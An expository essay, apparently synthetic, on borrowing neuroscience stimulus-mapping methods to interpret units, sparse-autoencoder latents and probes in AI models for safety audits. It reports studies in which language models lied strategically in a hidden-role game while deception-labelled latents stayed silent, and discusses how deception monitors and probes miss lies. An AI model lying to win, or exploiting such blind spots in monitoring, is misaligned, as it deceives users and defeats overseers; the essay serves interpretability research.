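# Lessons from neuroscience stimulus-mapping methods for finding out what units in AI systems encode

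## What it means to say that a unit encodes something

Sensory neuroscientists use stimulus mapping to find out what a neuron responds to. They show an animal many images or play it many sounds, record how strongly the neuron fires in response to each, and infer which property drives the firing. In the 1950s, physiologists found some cells that fire in response to a dot on a contrasting background and others that fire in response to a line at a particular orientation. Researchers now use much the same method to study the parts of image classifiers and language models.

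Safety audits are one reason for interest in what units encode. An auditor examines an AI model for behaviour such as lying, concealment or help with dangerous work, and may look at the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Anthropic used tools for examining internal activity in its 2026 alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The value of such evidence depends on what people mean when they say that part of a model "encodes" deception, because they use the word in several different ways.

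### Neurons, directions and latents

A *unit* is anything in a network whose response to an input is one number. The *input* is whatever the system is given, such as an image, a sound or a text, and in animal experiments it is usually called a stimulus. A unit is then a function, r = f(x), where x is the input and r is the response. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, treat a biological neuron this way, with r as its expected firing rate and the cell's recent history held constant.

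The function f has too many possible inputs to tabulate. A picture of only 100 pixels, each with ten levels of brightness, already allows 10¹⁰⁰ inputs. The shape of f may also be more complicated than a hill with one summit. DiMattina and Zhang point out that the strongest responses may lie along a ridge, where a range of inputs drives the unit equally strongly, or that an input may be a peak along one dimension and a valley along another.

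An artificial neuron is the simplest case. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. In an example from Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and outputs 0.67. Another neuron in the same layer has only negative weights, so it outputs zero.

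Neuroscientists approximate real cells with the *linear-nonlinear model*, r = g(w · x). The input x is projected on a *filter* w, the direction in input space along which the cell's response changes, and a nonlinear function g turns the result into the response r. For a cell in the visual cortex that detects edges, w is positive on one side of a line and negative on the other, and g keeps the firing rate from falling below zero. Some cells need several filters. A neuron in the first layer of an image network fits the model exactly. Deeper neurons also fit it if x is the activity of the layer below them, but generally not if x is the pixels.

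Many single neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cars and cats, which often makes them poor objects of study. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) therefore widens the definition of a unit. The joint activity f(x) of N neurons in response to an input x is a point in an N-dimensional *activation space*, and any direction u in that space gives a unit, f_u(x) = f(x) · u. A neuron is the special case in which u picks out one coordinate. In an image network, the study found directions for which the most strongly activating images resembled one another more than those for single neurons did. The finding largely held in three sets of recordings from visual areas of the brain. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) tested a similar comparison with 560 people, who found learned directions easier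 to make sense of than neurons. The image network also relied more on the learned directions, as measured by the drop in its output score when the experimenters set a unit to zero.

The usual explanation is *superposition*: a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them along directions that overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active components out of many. These components are the units in the autoencoder's hidden layer, and are called *latents*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token (a word or piece of a word), and together they explained at least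 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Each autoencoder latent computes ReLU(w · a + b), where a is the model's activation and w and b are learned parameters. This makes it a linear-nonlinear unit, and anyone with the autoencoder can look up its filter, w. But the filter applies to the activation, and many nonlinear layers separate the activation from the text, so finding out which texts drive the latent still requires running texts through the model.

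### Four claims in one word

Let X be a property that an input may have, such as containing an edge, a face or a false statement. "This unit encodes X" can mean any of the following.

1. *It responds to X.* Adding X to an input, with everything else unchanged, changes r.
2. *It responds only to X.* Hardly anything else changes r.
3. *An observer can read X from it.* Someone who sees r, and not the input, can tell whether X was there.
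4. *The system uses it for X.* Changing r directly changes what the system does about X.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) make similar distinctions for the brain in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. Their running example is a search for the neural response to the ripeness of apples. If every ripe apple in the experiment is red, a response to redness will look like a response to ripeness, and the experimenter needs ripe green apples to tell the two apart. The inputs must therefore satisfy the "everything else unchanged" condition in the definition above, and those in a convenient dataset may not.

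Pohl and colleagues also give measures based on mutual information. Let s be the value of X in an input and r the unit's response. The entropy H(s) is the uncertainty about s, in bits, before observing the unit, and the mutual information I(s;r) is how much knowing r reduces that uncertainty. The ratio I(s;r)/H(s) measures how well an observer can read X from the unit. The ratio I(s;r)/H(r) measures the share of the unit's variation that X explains, which is evidence about whether the unit responds only to X. Both ratios range from 0 to 1.

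A unit can carry substantial information about a feature that explains little of the unit's variation. In a made-up example, ten of a thousand transcripts contain a lie. Unit A is active on five of the lies and nothing else, while unit B is active on all ten lies and on ninety honest transcripts. Knowing A's activity removes 44% of the uncertainty about whether a transcript contains a lie, and knowing B's removes 42%. But lying explains only 7% of B's variation, compared with 78% of A's. The rest of A's variation is unexplained because A is inactive on half the lies. An auditor relying on A would therefore miss half the lies, while one relying on B would catch them all but raise nine false alarms for every lie caught.

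What can be read from a signal also depends on the decoder. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but only a complicated nonlinear decoder could extract it. For this reason Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish the information a state carries from its format. A common test of whether a format is usable is whether a *probe*, a simple and usually linear classifier, can recover the information. They add that information can be relevant and easy to decode but still play no part in behaviour.

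Only an *intervention*, a change made to the unit's activity, gives direct evidence of use. Pohl and colleagues cite experiments on area MT of the monkey brain, where many cells respond most strongly to motion in a particular direction. Electrically stimulating such cells biased the monkeys' reports towards that direction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a similar result in a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe could read the state of the board from the network's activations, and adding a vector that flipped one tile from "yours" to "mine" changed the predicted moves.

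The two kinds of test can disagree. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), interventions identified a small number of locations where a piece of information affected the output, and were far more selective than probes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls a pattern of activity a representation of X only if the pattern carries information about X, the system uses that information, and the pattern can be wrong about X.

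### A latent labelled "deception"

Large sets of latents come with labels, which a language model typically writes after reading texts that activate each latent. To check whether a model is lying, an auditor can search the labels for "deception", monitor the matching latents, and take their inactivity as a sign that it isn't.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents with deception-related labels respond when a model is known to be lying. They adapted a party game of hidden roles, using a prepared transcript in which the model is the secret leader of one faction and the other players demand to know which side it is on. The model will probably lose if it tells the truth, but may win if it lies. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. The researchers then examined labelled latents from Google's GemmaScope collection. Those labelled "deception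 and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Of the latents they expected to respond, only "secrecy in interactions" responded reliably.

They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying about its faction. They turned deception-related latents down as far as the tool allowed, and up as well, but the model kept lying. The same control did keep bananas out of the conversation when applied to a latent for bananas, so the tool itself worked. The study is preliminary, with between 2 and 30 games per model, and it does not establish whether the labels are wrong or whether lying depends on activity spread over many latents.

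The label rested on evidence that the latent responds to texts *about* deception. The auditor needed to tell from the latent whether the model *was deceiving* someone, which is a different claim and involves a different X. When Templeton and colleagues found such latents in Claude, they had warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are separate matters. Anyone who suppresses the latent hoping to make the model honest is also assuming that the model uses it to lie, which neither the label nor the texts behind it can establish.

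A latent can also be silent because it misses some inputs that match its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model texts that activate a latent, had it write ten more of the same kind, and counted how many of those also activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with highly interpretable examples, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts does not explain these failures. Human judges found 79% of a sample of the texts that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for genuine examples. So a latent labelled "harmful requests" may miss many harmful requests even if every example listed for it fits the label.

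A model may contain traces of a lie even when the latents being checked are silent. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), probes that used the latents of Gemma-2-27B together detected deception about as well as probes on the raw activations, though usually slightly worse. DeLeeuw and colleagues report a similar result for a simulated stock trader with inside information, where the latents together separated runs in which the model traded from runs in which it refused. That result is weak evidence about deception, because the latents that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns" and may simply have responded to the trade itself. Probes can also lead to the opposite error. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note that deception probes pick up spurious correlations and flag honest answers, so an observer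 may infer deception from a direction that also responds to many other things.

### Fixed input sets and closed-loop search

Methods for learning about f fall into two families. In one, the experimenter chooses the inputs beforehand, records the responses and analyses them afterwards. This family includes *reverse correlation*, which estimates a unit's filter from the statistics of the inputs that made it respond. The simplest version averages those inputs, weighting each by its response. The family also includes the most common method in AI research, which is to collect *top-activating examples*, the inputs in a dataset to which the unit responds most strongly.

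In the other family, *closed-loop search*, the experimenter makes new inputs step by step, choosing each based on the responses to earlier ones. *Feature Visualization* compares the two families for image networks. Optimised images can cover cases that are missing from the dataset, but they bring new difficulties, including high-frequency artefacts and a lack of variety.

Both families of methods relate inputs to a unit's responses without manipulating the unit directly, so neither can show by itself that the system uses the unit for anything.

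### How a model differs from a brain

Neuroscientists developed these methods under conditions that AI researchers mostly do not face. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages of working on an artificial network. The table below gives the main ones, along with one disadvantage, which is the nature of text.

| | Neuron in a brain | Unit in an AI model | Possible source of error |
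|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | Vary between trials; change with adaptation | Same input, same number, apart from rounding | Noise |
| Weights and gradients | Largely unknown | Available exactly | Guessing f from responses alone |
| Trials | As many as the session allows | Millions | Too few inputs |
| Coverage | A small sample of cells | Every unit at once | Unrepresentative choice of units |
| Inputs | Images and sounds, which vary smoothly | Images too, but also text, which comes in discrete tokens | Correlated inputs; no small steps |

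Pohl and colleagues do not expect any feature to explain all of a neuron's variation, because noise, arousal and mind wandering also affect it. In a model with fixed weights, the complete input determines the response exactly, so any variation that X fails to explain must come from something else in the input, which an auditor can look for.

Researchers can also use the weights to compute *gradients*, the slopes of the unit's response with respect to each number in the input, which a physiologist has to estimate from noisy trials. Interventions are easy, and different laboratories can study the same unit years apart, whereas a physiologist soon loses the cell. All of this requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor who can only send prompts and read answers doesn't have.

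Stimulus-mapping methods are harder to apply to text than to images. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but no word lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". A language model turns each token into a list of numbers that can be varied smoothly, but most of the intermediate values correspond to no text. Neuroscientists also designed some of these methods for random patterns, which text does not resemble because its words occur together far too regularly.

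Each of these differences may or may not remove a bias that neuroscientists face, so we have to check each method separately. For example, running more trials helps against noise, but it doesn't obviously help when all the ripe apples in a dataset are red.

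## Averaging the inputs that excite a unit, and correcting the average

The simplest way to estimate a unit's filter is to show it many random inputs and average the ones that excite it. A physiologist might show a retina flickering random patterns and collect the pattern that came just before each spike (each firing of the neuron). The mean of the collected patterns is the *spike-triggered average*, or STA. Pixels that affect the cell will be bright, or dark, in more than half of these patterns, while pixels that don't will be bright in about half and average out to grey.

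Most units in AI models produce a graded number instead of a spike, so each input counts in proportion to the response it drew:

STA = E[r x]

Here E[·] is the mean over all the inputs shown. The formula applies to inputs that average to zero, so the experimenter subtracts their mean first. Physiologists usually also divide by the average response, which changes the length of the STA but not its direction. Only the direction matters for finding w, because adjusting the nonlinear function g can compensate for any change in the length of w.

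*Spike-triggered neural characterization*, by Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, reviews the use of the spike-triggered average (STA) on auditory neurons, the retina's output cells and edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) applied the method to artificial networks, in one case by averaging the noise patterns that a network had classified as each digit.

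### Why the average points along the filter

Suppose the unit fits the linear-nonlinear model, r = g(w · x), and the inputs are Gaussian white noise, whose components vary independently with the same bell-shaped distribution. Each input has a part along w and a part perpendicular to w. Reversing the perpendicular part gives a mirror-image input of the same length, which is equally likely under Gaussian white noise. Both inputs have the same projection w · x, so they produce the same response. Their perpendicular parts therefore cancel in the average, leaving only the part along w. With enough inputs, the STA is a multiple of w whatever the shape of g, unless the parts along w cancel too.

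This argument requires only that the input distribution be *spherically symmetric*, meaning that inputs of equal length are equally likely, as Samengo and Gollisch (2012) explain in *Spike-triggered covariance*. The distribution need not be Gaussian. Without spherical symmetry, the STA usually deviates systematically from w, and the deviation does not shrink as data accumulate.

White inputs are not necessarily spherically symmetric. In one simulation by Schwartz and colleagues, each input had a single non-zero component, equal to +1 or −1. The components were uncorrelated and had equal variance, but the STA still shifted strongly towards one of the axes. This happened because the STA's i-th component is proportional to g(wᵢ) − g(−wᵢ) for such inputs, so the nonlinearity g distorts each weight separately. If g squares positive projections and sets negative ones to zero, true weights of 2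 and 1 come out as 4 and 1. In a second simulation, each component was uniformly distributed, and the STA shifted towards a corner of the input space.

Ordinary sampling error does shrink with more data. The typical angle between the estimate and the filter is proportional to √(d/N), where d is the number of input dimensions and N the number of spikes, so halving it takes four times as many spikes. Experiments in the primary visual cortex typically needed at least 100 spikes per dimension. An AI model can supply millions of responses, but sparse latents are rarely active. In the largest of the three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 of 34 million latents were active on an average token, so an average latent is active less than once in 110,000 tokens. If the same ratio of 100 per dimension applied to latents, estimating a filter with 1,000 components for an average latent would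 take 100,000 active tokens, and so more than 11 billion tokens of text.

### Correlated inputs and the covariance correction

Unlike white noise, photographs, speech and text contain correlations. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similarly bright, so an STA computed from photographs includes pixels that don't drive the unit but are correlated with pixels that do.

If the inputs are correlated but still Gaussian, there is an exact remedy. Let C be the inputs' covariance matrix, whose entry C_ij is the average product of components i and j. For any smooth function F of Gaussian inputs with zero mean,

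E[x_i F(x)] = Σ_j C_ij E[∂F/∂x_j].

This identity follows from the shape of the Gaussian density p(x), which satisfies x_i p = −Σ_j C_ij ∂p/∂x_j. Multiplying both sides by F and integrating by parts moves the derivative from p to F. Now let F be the unit's response, g(w · x). Its derivative with respect to x_j is w_j g′(w · x), so

STA = E[g′(w · x)] C w.

The expectation in front is a single number, so the STA is proportional to the filter multiplied by C. Multiplying the STA by the inverse matrix C⁻¹ recovers the filter, up to that constant factor.

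Suppose two pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and a unit responds only to the first, so that w = (1, 0). The STA points along C w = (1, 0.8), which makes the second pixel look almost as important as the first. Multiplying this vector by C⁻¹ gives (1, 0) again.

In *Learning quadratic receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli*, Rajan, Marre and Tkačik (2012) give this correction as the way to get an unbiased filter from correlated Gaussian inputs. It also works for any *elliptically symmetric* distribution, meaning one that results from stretching or compressing a spherically symmetric distribution along some directions. *A Generalized Linear Model for Estimating Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields* states that there is no general guarantee outside this class.

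Even where the guarantee holds, the correction amplifies noise. In the two-pixel case, C⁻¹ multiplies an error in the difference between the pixels by 5 and an error in their sum by only 0.56. The two pixels rarely differ much, so the data contain little evidence about how the unit responds when they do. In images, fine details are the poorly sampled directions. If power is inversely proportional to the square of spatial frequency, as it roughly is in natural scenes, the correction amplifies a pattern a hundred times as much when the pattern is ten times finer. A corrected STA can therefore look like fine-grained speckle even when the filter is smooth.

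Sometimes the correction also removes the property under study. *Figure-ground responsive fields of monkey V4 neurons estimated from natural image patches* examines how cells in V4, an intermediate visual area, respond to the extent of a figure and its background. Removing the correlations from a picture amounts to differentiating it in space, which keeps the borders and fine detail but loses the extent of the figure, so the researchers left the correlations in.

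### Why the correction fails on natural inputs

The corrected STA, C⁻¹E[r x], is also the formula for linear regression, so it gives the weights of the best linear prediction of r from the components of x. Many linear probes use the same calculation. The link to regression makes it easier to see what goes wrong when the inputs are not Gaussian.

Let u = w · x be the projection that determines the response r. If r is a straight-line function of u, regression finds w on any input distribution with an invertible covariance matrix, because a straight line fits perfectly and no other component can improve the fit. If r is a curved function of u, the line leaves an error, and regression gives weight to any other component that reduces it. With Gaussian inputs, no other component can reduce the error, because the average value of every component among inputs with a given u is a straight-line function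 of u and so can't help a linear fit match the curve. In natural inputs, the average of some other component often follows a curve in u, and if that curve resembles the curve in the response, the component receives a weight that it should not have.

Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, derived the size of the error for inputs that are slightly non-Gaussian. They multiplied a Gaussian density by exp(εH(x)), up to normalisation, where H describes the departure from the Gaussian shape and ε its strength. For a filter of unit length, the corrected STA is then, to first order in ε,

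const · w + ε E[(r − u E[r′]) ∂H/∂x].

The bracket is the response minus a straight line, and r′ is the slope of the response with respect to u. The error term is the average of the bracket times the slope of H, so it is nonzero only if the response is nonlinear and the inputs are non-Gaussian. If the response is linear, the bracket is constant and the term averages to zero.

Noise in the unit helps the correction. Sharpee and colleagues simulated a neuron with a sharp threshold and added noise to the projection before the threshold. When the noise had about six times the spread of the projection, the average response rose almost in a straight line as the projection increased, and the correction worked on photographs. When the noise had only six hundredths of that spread, the correction failed. An AI model's units have no noise between trials, which removes one source of sampling error but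 also means that nothing smooths their sharp thresholds.

The corrected STA is right for a ReLU unit in one special case, which Schwartz and colleagues mention for neurons. The unit's threshold must be at zero, and every input x must be exactly as likely as its opposite −x. ReLU(u) equals (u + |u|)/2, and with such inputs the |u| term contributes nothing to the STA, so only the linear term is left, and the correction works for that term. An auditor cannot count on this exception for a sparse autoencoder latent that is active on very few inputs, because such a latent has in effect a high threshold.

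### A worked example with unlimited data

Suppose a unit in a language model has a response of 1 to texts with a positive tone and 0 to all others. Let x₁ be the tone of a text, with the values −1, 0 and 1 for negative, neutral and positive, and probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Let x₂ = x₁² − 1/2 + n be the text's emotional intensity, where n is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. Intensity therefore tends to be higher for positive and negative texts than for neutral ones. It has no effect on the unit's response, so the filter is (1, 0).

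| Tone x₁ | Intensity x₂ | Probability | Response r |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 or 1 | 1/8 each | 0 |
| 0 | −1 or 0 | 1/4 each | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1/8 each | 1 |

Both components have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/2. They are uncorrelated, because high intensity occurs with negative tone as often as with positive tone. The inputs are therefore white by the usual test.

The STA is the average of r x. A quarter of the texts have x₁ = 1, and their average intensity is 1/2, so the STA is (0.25, 0.125). Since C is 1/2 times the identity matrix, the correction doubles this to (0.5, 0.25). The estimate is 27 degrees away from the true filter, and an auditor who trusted it would report that the unit responds to emotional intensity about half as strongly as to positive tone. These numbers are exact expectations, so more data will not change them.

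The unit's response can also be written as r = x₁/2 + x₁²/2. A straight line in x₁ fits the first term but not the second. Because x₂ happens to be a noisy copy of x₁², including x₂ in the fit halves the squared error. The regression correctly finds the best linear prediction of the unit's response, which is not the same thing as the unit's filter.

Without the noise n, intensity depends entirely on tone, and only three combinations occur: (−1, 0.5), (0, −0.5) and (1, 0.5). The corrected STA becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the formula r = 1/4 + x₁/2 + x₂/2 gives exactly the right response to all three. The data therefore fit both a unit with a threshold on tone alone and a linear unit that weighs tone and intensity equally, and no analysis of these data can tell the two apart. The auditor needs a new kind of input, like the ripe green apples in the earlier example. Given a calm but positive text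 at (1, −0.5), the threshold unit would respond with 1 and the linear unit with 0.5.

With the noise in place, the data contain evidence against the linear account. Some texts with a positive tone are intense and some are not, and the unit's response is 1 for all of them. An auditor can see this by comparing texts with the same x₁, but not by averaging alone.

### How large the error is on photographs and sounds

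Sharpee and colleagues measured the failure on a simulated cell whose filter they had chosen. The inputs were 30-by-30-pixel patches of black-and-white photographs. The filter was a small striped pattern like those of edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex. The cell fired when a patch's projection onto the filter, plus a little noise, exceeded a threshold. To exclude sampling error, they weighted every patch by its exact firing probability, which is equivalent to having infinitely many trials.

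The corrected STA had an overlap of about 0.14 with the true filter, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the two directions are perpendicular. The angle between them was about 82 degrees. Another simulation showed that the correlations alone did not cause the error. The correction recovered the filter when the inputs were Gaussian noise with the same covariance matrix as the photographs, but it returned an altered version when the inputs were the photographs.

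Besides being correlated, natural inputs depart from a Gaussian because their intensities are lopsided around the mean. A natural scene has many dark pixels and a few extremely bright ones. Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions*, point out that this asymmetry biases the estimate separately from any correlation. Simmons, Prentice and colleagues (2013), in *Transformation of stimulus correlations by the retina*, faced both problems when recording from the guinea pig retina. With about 7,000 spikes per cell in each condition, they could estimate filters from white noise and from weakly correlated patterns, but they did not attempt it for natural movies.

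An example from a model of hearing is closer to what AI researchers do when they read a unit's top-activating examples and look for what they share. In *Learning Mid-Level Auditory Codes from Natural Sound Statistics*, Młynarski and McDermott (2017) trained a two-layer model on speech recordings and, separately, on environmental sounds and animal calls. Each of the 128 units in the first layer has a *kernel*, a short pattern of frequencies over time. The model reconstructs a sound by adding up kernels, so the researchers know every kernel exactly.

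Młynarski and McDermott then averaged the sounds that strongly activated each unit, as a physiologist would. For one example first-layer unit, the average differed strongly from the known kernel, which they attribute to correlations in natural sounds. Speech sounds that contain the kernel usually also contain other features that occur with it, and the average includes both.

This example shows individual units rather than measuring all of them, and correlations may not fully explain it. A kernel describes what a unit adds to the reconstruction, but the unit's activity also depends on the other units, because they compete to account for the same sound. The distinction also matters for sparse autoencoders, where each latent has one vector that determines when it is active and another that it adds to the reconstruction. If the average of a latent's exciting inputs is compared with the second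 vector, the mismatch combines the bias of averaging with a real difference between the two vectors.

Units in the model's second layer have no single kernel to check against. To describe one of these units, the researchers ran the model in reverse. They switched on that unit with all others off, generated many sound patterns from it, and averaged them. This method uses no recordings, so it avoids the correlations in them. Again, the result differed from the average of the sounds that activated the unit.

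One second-layer unit shows how the problem affects labels. The 25 speech excerpts that drove it most strongly in the positive direction were all vowels spoken by men, and 23 of the 25 that drove it most strongly in the negative direction were vowels spoken by women. The two groups also differed clearly in pitch, and because low voices mostly belong to men, the examples fit the label "low pitch" as well as they fit "male speaker". Separating the two would take recordings of high-voiced men and low-voiced women.

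### Units that respond equally to opposites

For some units, the STA is zero. Many cells in the visual cortex, called *complex cells*, respond equally to a pattern and to its photographic negative. The standard model of a complex cell projects the input onto two filters and adds the squares of the projections: r = (w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)². An input x and its opposite −x produce the same response, so they cancel in the average. Artificial networks can produce the same behaviour with two ReLU neurons that have opposite filters. Their outputs add up to |w · x|, so a unit in the next layer that sums them has an STA of zero for any symmetric set of inputs.

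*Spike-triggered covariance* measures a change in the spread of the inputs instead of a change in their mean. The experimenter computes the covariance matrix with each input weighted by its response, then subtracts the ordinary covariance matrix. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian white noise with a variance of 1 and the response is r = x₁². Strong responses come from inputs with x₁ far from zero on either side. Weighting therefore raises the variance of x₁ from 1 to 3 and leaves the variance of every other component at 1.

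In general, the experimenter finds the filters from the *eigenvectors* of the difference matrix, the directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning them. The *eigenvalue* of each eigenvector is the change in variance along that direction, positive if the inputs before a spike vary more than usual and negative if they vary less. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall explain in *What causes a neuron to spike?* that if the inputs are Gaussian and the response depends on K filters, exactly K eigenvalues differ from zero. For correlated Gaussian inputs, the experimenter also multiplies the eigenvectors by C⁻¹.

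In simulations from *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), the spike-triggered average had a correlation of only 0.061 with the filter of a symmetric unit, while the leading direction from spike-triggered covariance reached 0.989. *Features and dimensions* describes how researchers used spike-triggered covariance on motion-sensitive neurons in the fly to count the features that a neuron responds to, as well as identify them.

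With real data, every eigenvalue differs slightly from zero by chance. To find the range that chance produces, Schwartz and colleagues shift the spikes in time relative to the inputs, which destroys any true relation between them, and repeat the analysis a thousand times. They count only eigenvalues outside this range as evidence of a filter.

The method recovers the space that the filters span, not the individual filters. The STA has the same limitation when there are several filters. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a cell that combines four edge-detecting filters at different orientations by squaring the positive projections and adding them up. Its STA looked like a round spot with a surround and had no preferred orientation, although none of the cell's filters was round. An auditor could be similarly misled about a unit that responds to any of several distinct kinds of text, since their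 average may describe a kind of text that the unit has no particular response to.

Spike-triggered covariance also has a stricter input requirement, since its standard form needs a Gaussian distribution rather than just spherical symmetry. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a cell with one excitatory filter and two suppressive ones. With Gaussian inputs the analysis found the two suppressive directions, but with binary inputs, whose components take only two values, it found four, two of which did not exist. The artefact arose because binary inputs with a large projection on the excitatory filter vary less in some other directions. The researchers removed it by dividing the inputs into slices according to that projection and equalising the covariance within each slice. They warn that no generic recipe exists, but Samengo and Gollisch extended the method to all spherically symmetric inputs.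 They used the fact that, with such inputs, the variance changes by the same amount in every irrelevant direction, so the filters stand out as exceptions.

Both methods also assume that the response depends only on the input under analysis. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall simulated a neuron that adds up its recent input, fires at a threshold and then resets. The reset makes each spike depend on the time since the last one, so neither the STA nor spike-triggered covariance recovered the true filter, even with Gaussian white noise. They had to restrict the analysis to spikes that followed a long silence. A language model has no such reset, but an auditor can recreate the problem by treating the current token as the whole input when the unit also depends on earlier tokens.

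### Maximally informative dimensions

Sharpee and colleagues proposed a method that does not require Gaussian inputs. It starts from the observation that, for any distribution of inputs, nothing about an input beyond its projection on the filter helps to predict the response.

The method tries out candidate directions. For a candidate v, the experimenter projects all inputs on v and makes two histograms of the projections, one for every input shown, P(u), and one for the inputs that led to a spike, P(u | spike). The more the histograms differ, the more the projection reveals about the response. The measure of the difference is the information per spike, in bits:

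I(v) = Σ_u P(u | spike) log₂ [P(u | spike) / P(u)].

The researchers then used gradient ascent to find the v that maximizes I(v), occasionally accepting a step that lowered I(v) so that the search would not get stuck on a minor peak. They called the resulting directions *maximally informative dimensions*. The method assumes nothing about the shape of g, which the experimenter can estimate afterwards from the ratio of the two histograms.

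On the photographs where the corrected STA reached an overlap of 0.14, this method reached 0.92 with about 50,000 spikes. If anything, the comparison favours the STA, because its figure came from the equivalent of unlimited trials. This method's remaining error is sampling error, which falls roughly as D/(2N) for D input dimensions and N spikes.

In a second test, Sharpee and colleagues played two recordings to a simulated auditory neuron, one of English prose and one of Russian prose, each read by a native speaker. The STA differed between the two languages, and neither version matched the filter, because the recordings have different correlations. The most informative directions for English and Russian overlapped almost perfectly with each other and with the true filter. An experimenter who had only the STAs might have concluded that the neuron processes the two languages differently. Similarly,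 a unit in an AI system can appear to encode different things in different text corpora because the corpora have different correlations.

If the most informative direction does change with the inputs, Sharpee and colleagues suggest that the neuron may have adapted, as real neurons do. Simmons and colleagues fitted the whole linear-nonlinear model by maximum likelihood, another method suited to correlated inputs. They found that retinal cells responded faster and tended to have stronger inhibitory surrounds when the patterns were more correlated. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) accounts for adaptation by computing a separate STA for each level of contrast. A model with fixed weights does not adapt in this sense. If a unit's filter seems to change between two datasets even with a sound method, this is probably because one filter is too simple to describe the unit.

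The method has limits that matter for models with thousands of dimensions. Sharpee and colleagues also tried it on a simulated complex cell with two filters. One direction captured only about 60% of the available information, and they had to search for two directions at once to capture the rest. A random direction was also likely to capture 60%, because correlations in natural images are so strong that almost any direction overlaps with the relevant ones. A direction can therefore be highly informative about a unit's response without being close to its filter. If the experimenter searches for fewer directions than the unit has filters, correlations can also cause the best answer to lie partly outside the space that the filters span.

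Rajan and colleagues consider it intractable to search for more than two or three filters with ordinary recordings, because filling the histograms takes too much data. They describe alternatives that use a quadratic function of the input instead of an unrestricted function of many filters. These alternatives can describe complex cells and work with natural inputs.

With discrete inputs, maximising information may also fail to distinguish the true filter from a biased estimate. In the worked example, the true filter (1, 0) yields 2 bits per spike, the most possible for a unit that fires a quarter of the time, but the biased estimate (0.5, 0.25) yields the same. Projections onto the estimate are at least 0.5 for every positive text and at most 0 for all the others, so a threshold between those values reproduces the responses exactly. Both directions fit the responses because there are only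 six possible inputs. Photographs fill the space between such points much more densely than a limited set of texts does.

### Using the weights instead

An auditor with access to a model's weights can compute the gradient of a unit's response with respect to the input, which physiologists can't do. For a linear-nonlinear unit, this gradient is g′(w · x) w, which points along w or directly against it wherever it isn't zero. The average gradient therefore gives the filter without any assumption about the distribution of inputs. The derivation of the covariance correction assumed Gaussian inputs only to infer this average gradient from responses, so an auditor who can compute it directly doesn't need the assumption. For a symmetric unit, the gradients at x and −x cancel, but each still lies along the filter, so analyzing their spread recovers the filter.

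Gradients can also distinguish between explanations that fit the data equally well, because they measure the effect of a small change in one component with the others held fixed, even if that change never occurs in the dataset. If the response of the unit in the noise-free example rose smoothly instead of jumping at a threshold, its gradient would show that intensity has no effect.

But a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an input. For a ReLU unit that is off, the gradient is zero, so it doesn't show what would turn the unit on. Deep units generally have no fixed filter, so their gradients point in different directions for different inputs, and averaging them can again produce a description that fits none of those inputs. For text, small changes to the input produce values that don't correspond to any word.

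An auditor who has to rely on averages can check them for bias by testing the method on units whose filters are known. Schwartz and colleagues recommend running simulated neurons on the same inputs as the real one and checking whether the analysis returns the filters that the experimenter put in. This test takes little compute with an AI model. The auditor chooses a direction w, computes g(w · x) for the texts or images in the dataset, and compares the corrected STA with w. The size of the error depends on g, which the auditor doesn't know for the real unit, so the test should include several shapes, from gentle curves to sharp thresholds. Sparse autoencoders allow a similar check on real units, since each latent's filter w is known. An auditor can average the model's activations, weighted by the latent's response, apply the correction, and measure how far the result is from w.

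## Reading a property with a linear probe

An auditor often starts with a property, such as lying, but no unit to study. A linear probe provides one. The auditor runs texts with and without the property through the model, records the activations at one layer as a vector x, and looks for weights w that make w · x high for the first group and low for the second. These weights define a direction in activation space, which serves as a unit whose filter the auditor knows exactly. Knowing the filter doesn't establish that the direction has much to do with lying.

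### Labels in place of spikes

The simplest probe is the *difference of means*. Let y be 1 for texts with the property and 0 for the others, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of the two groups. The probe's direction is

d = μ₁ − μ₀.

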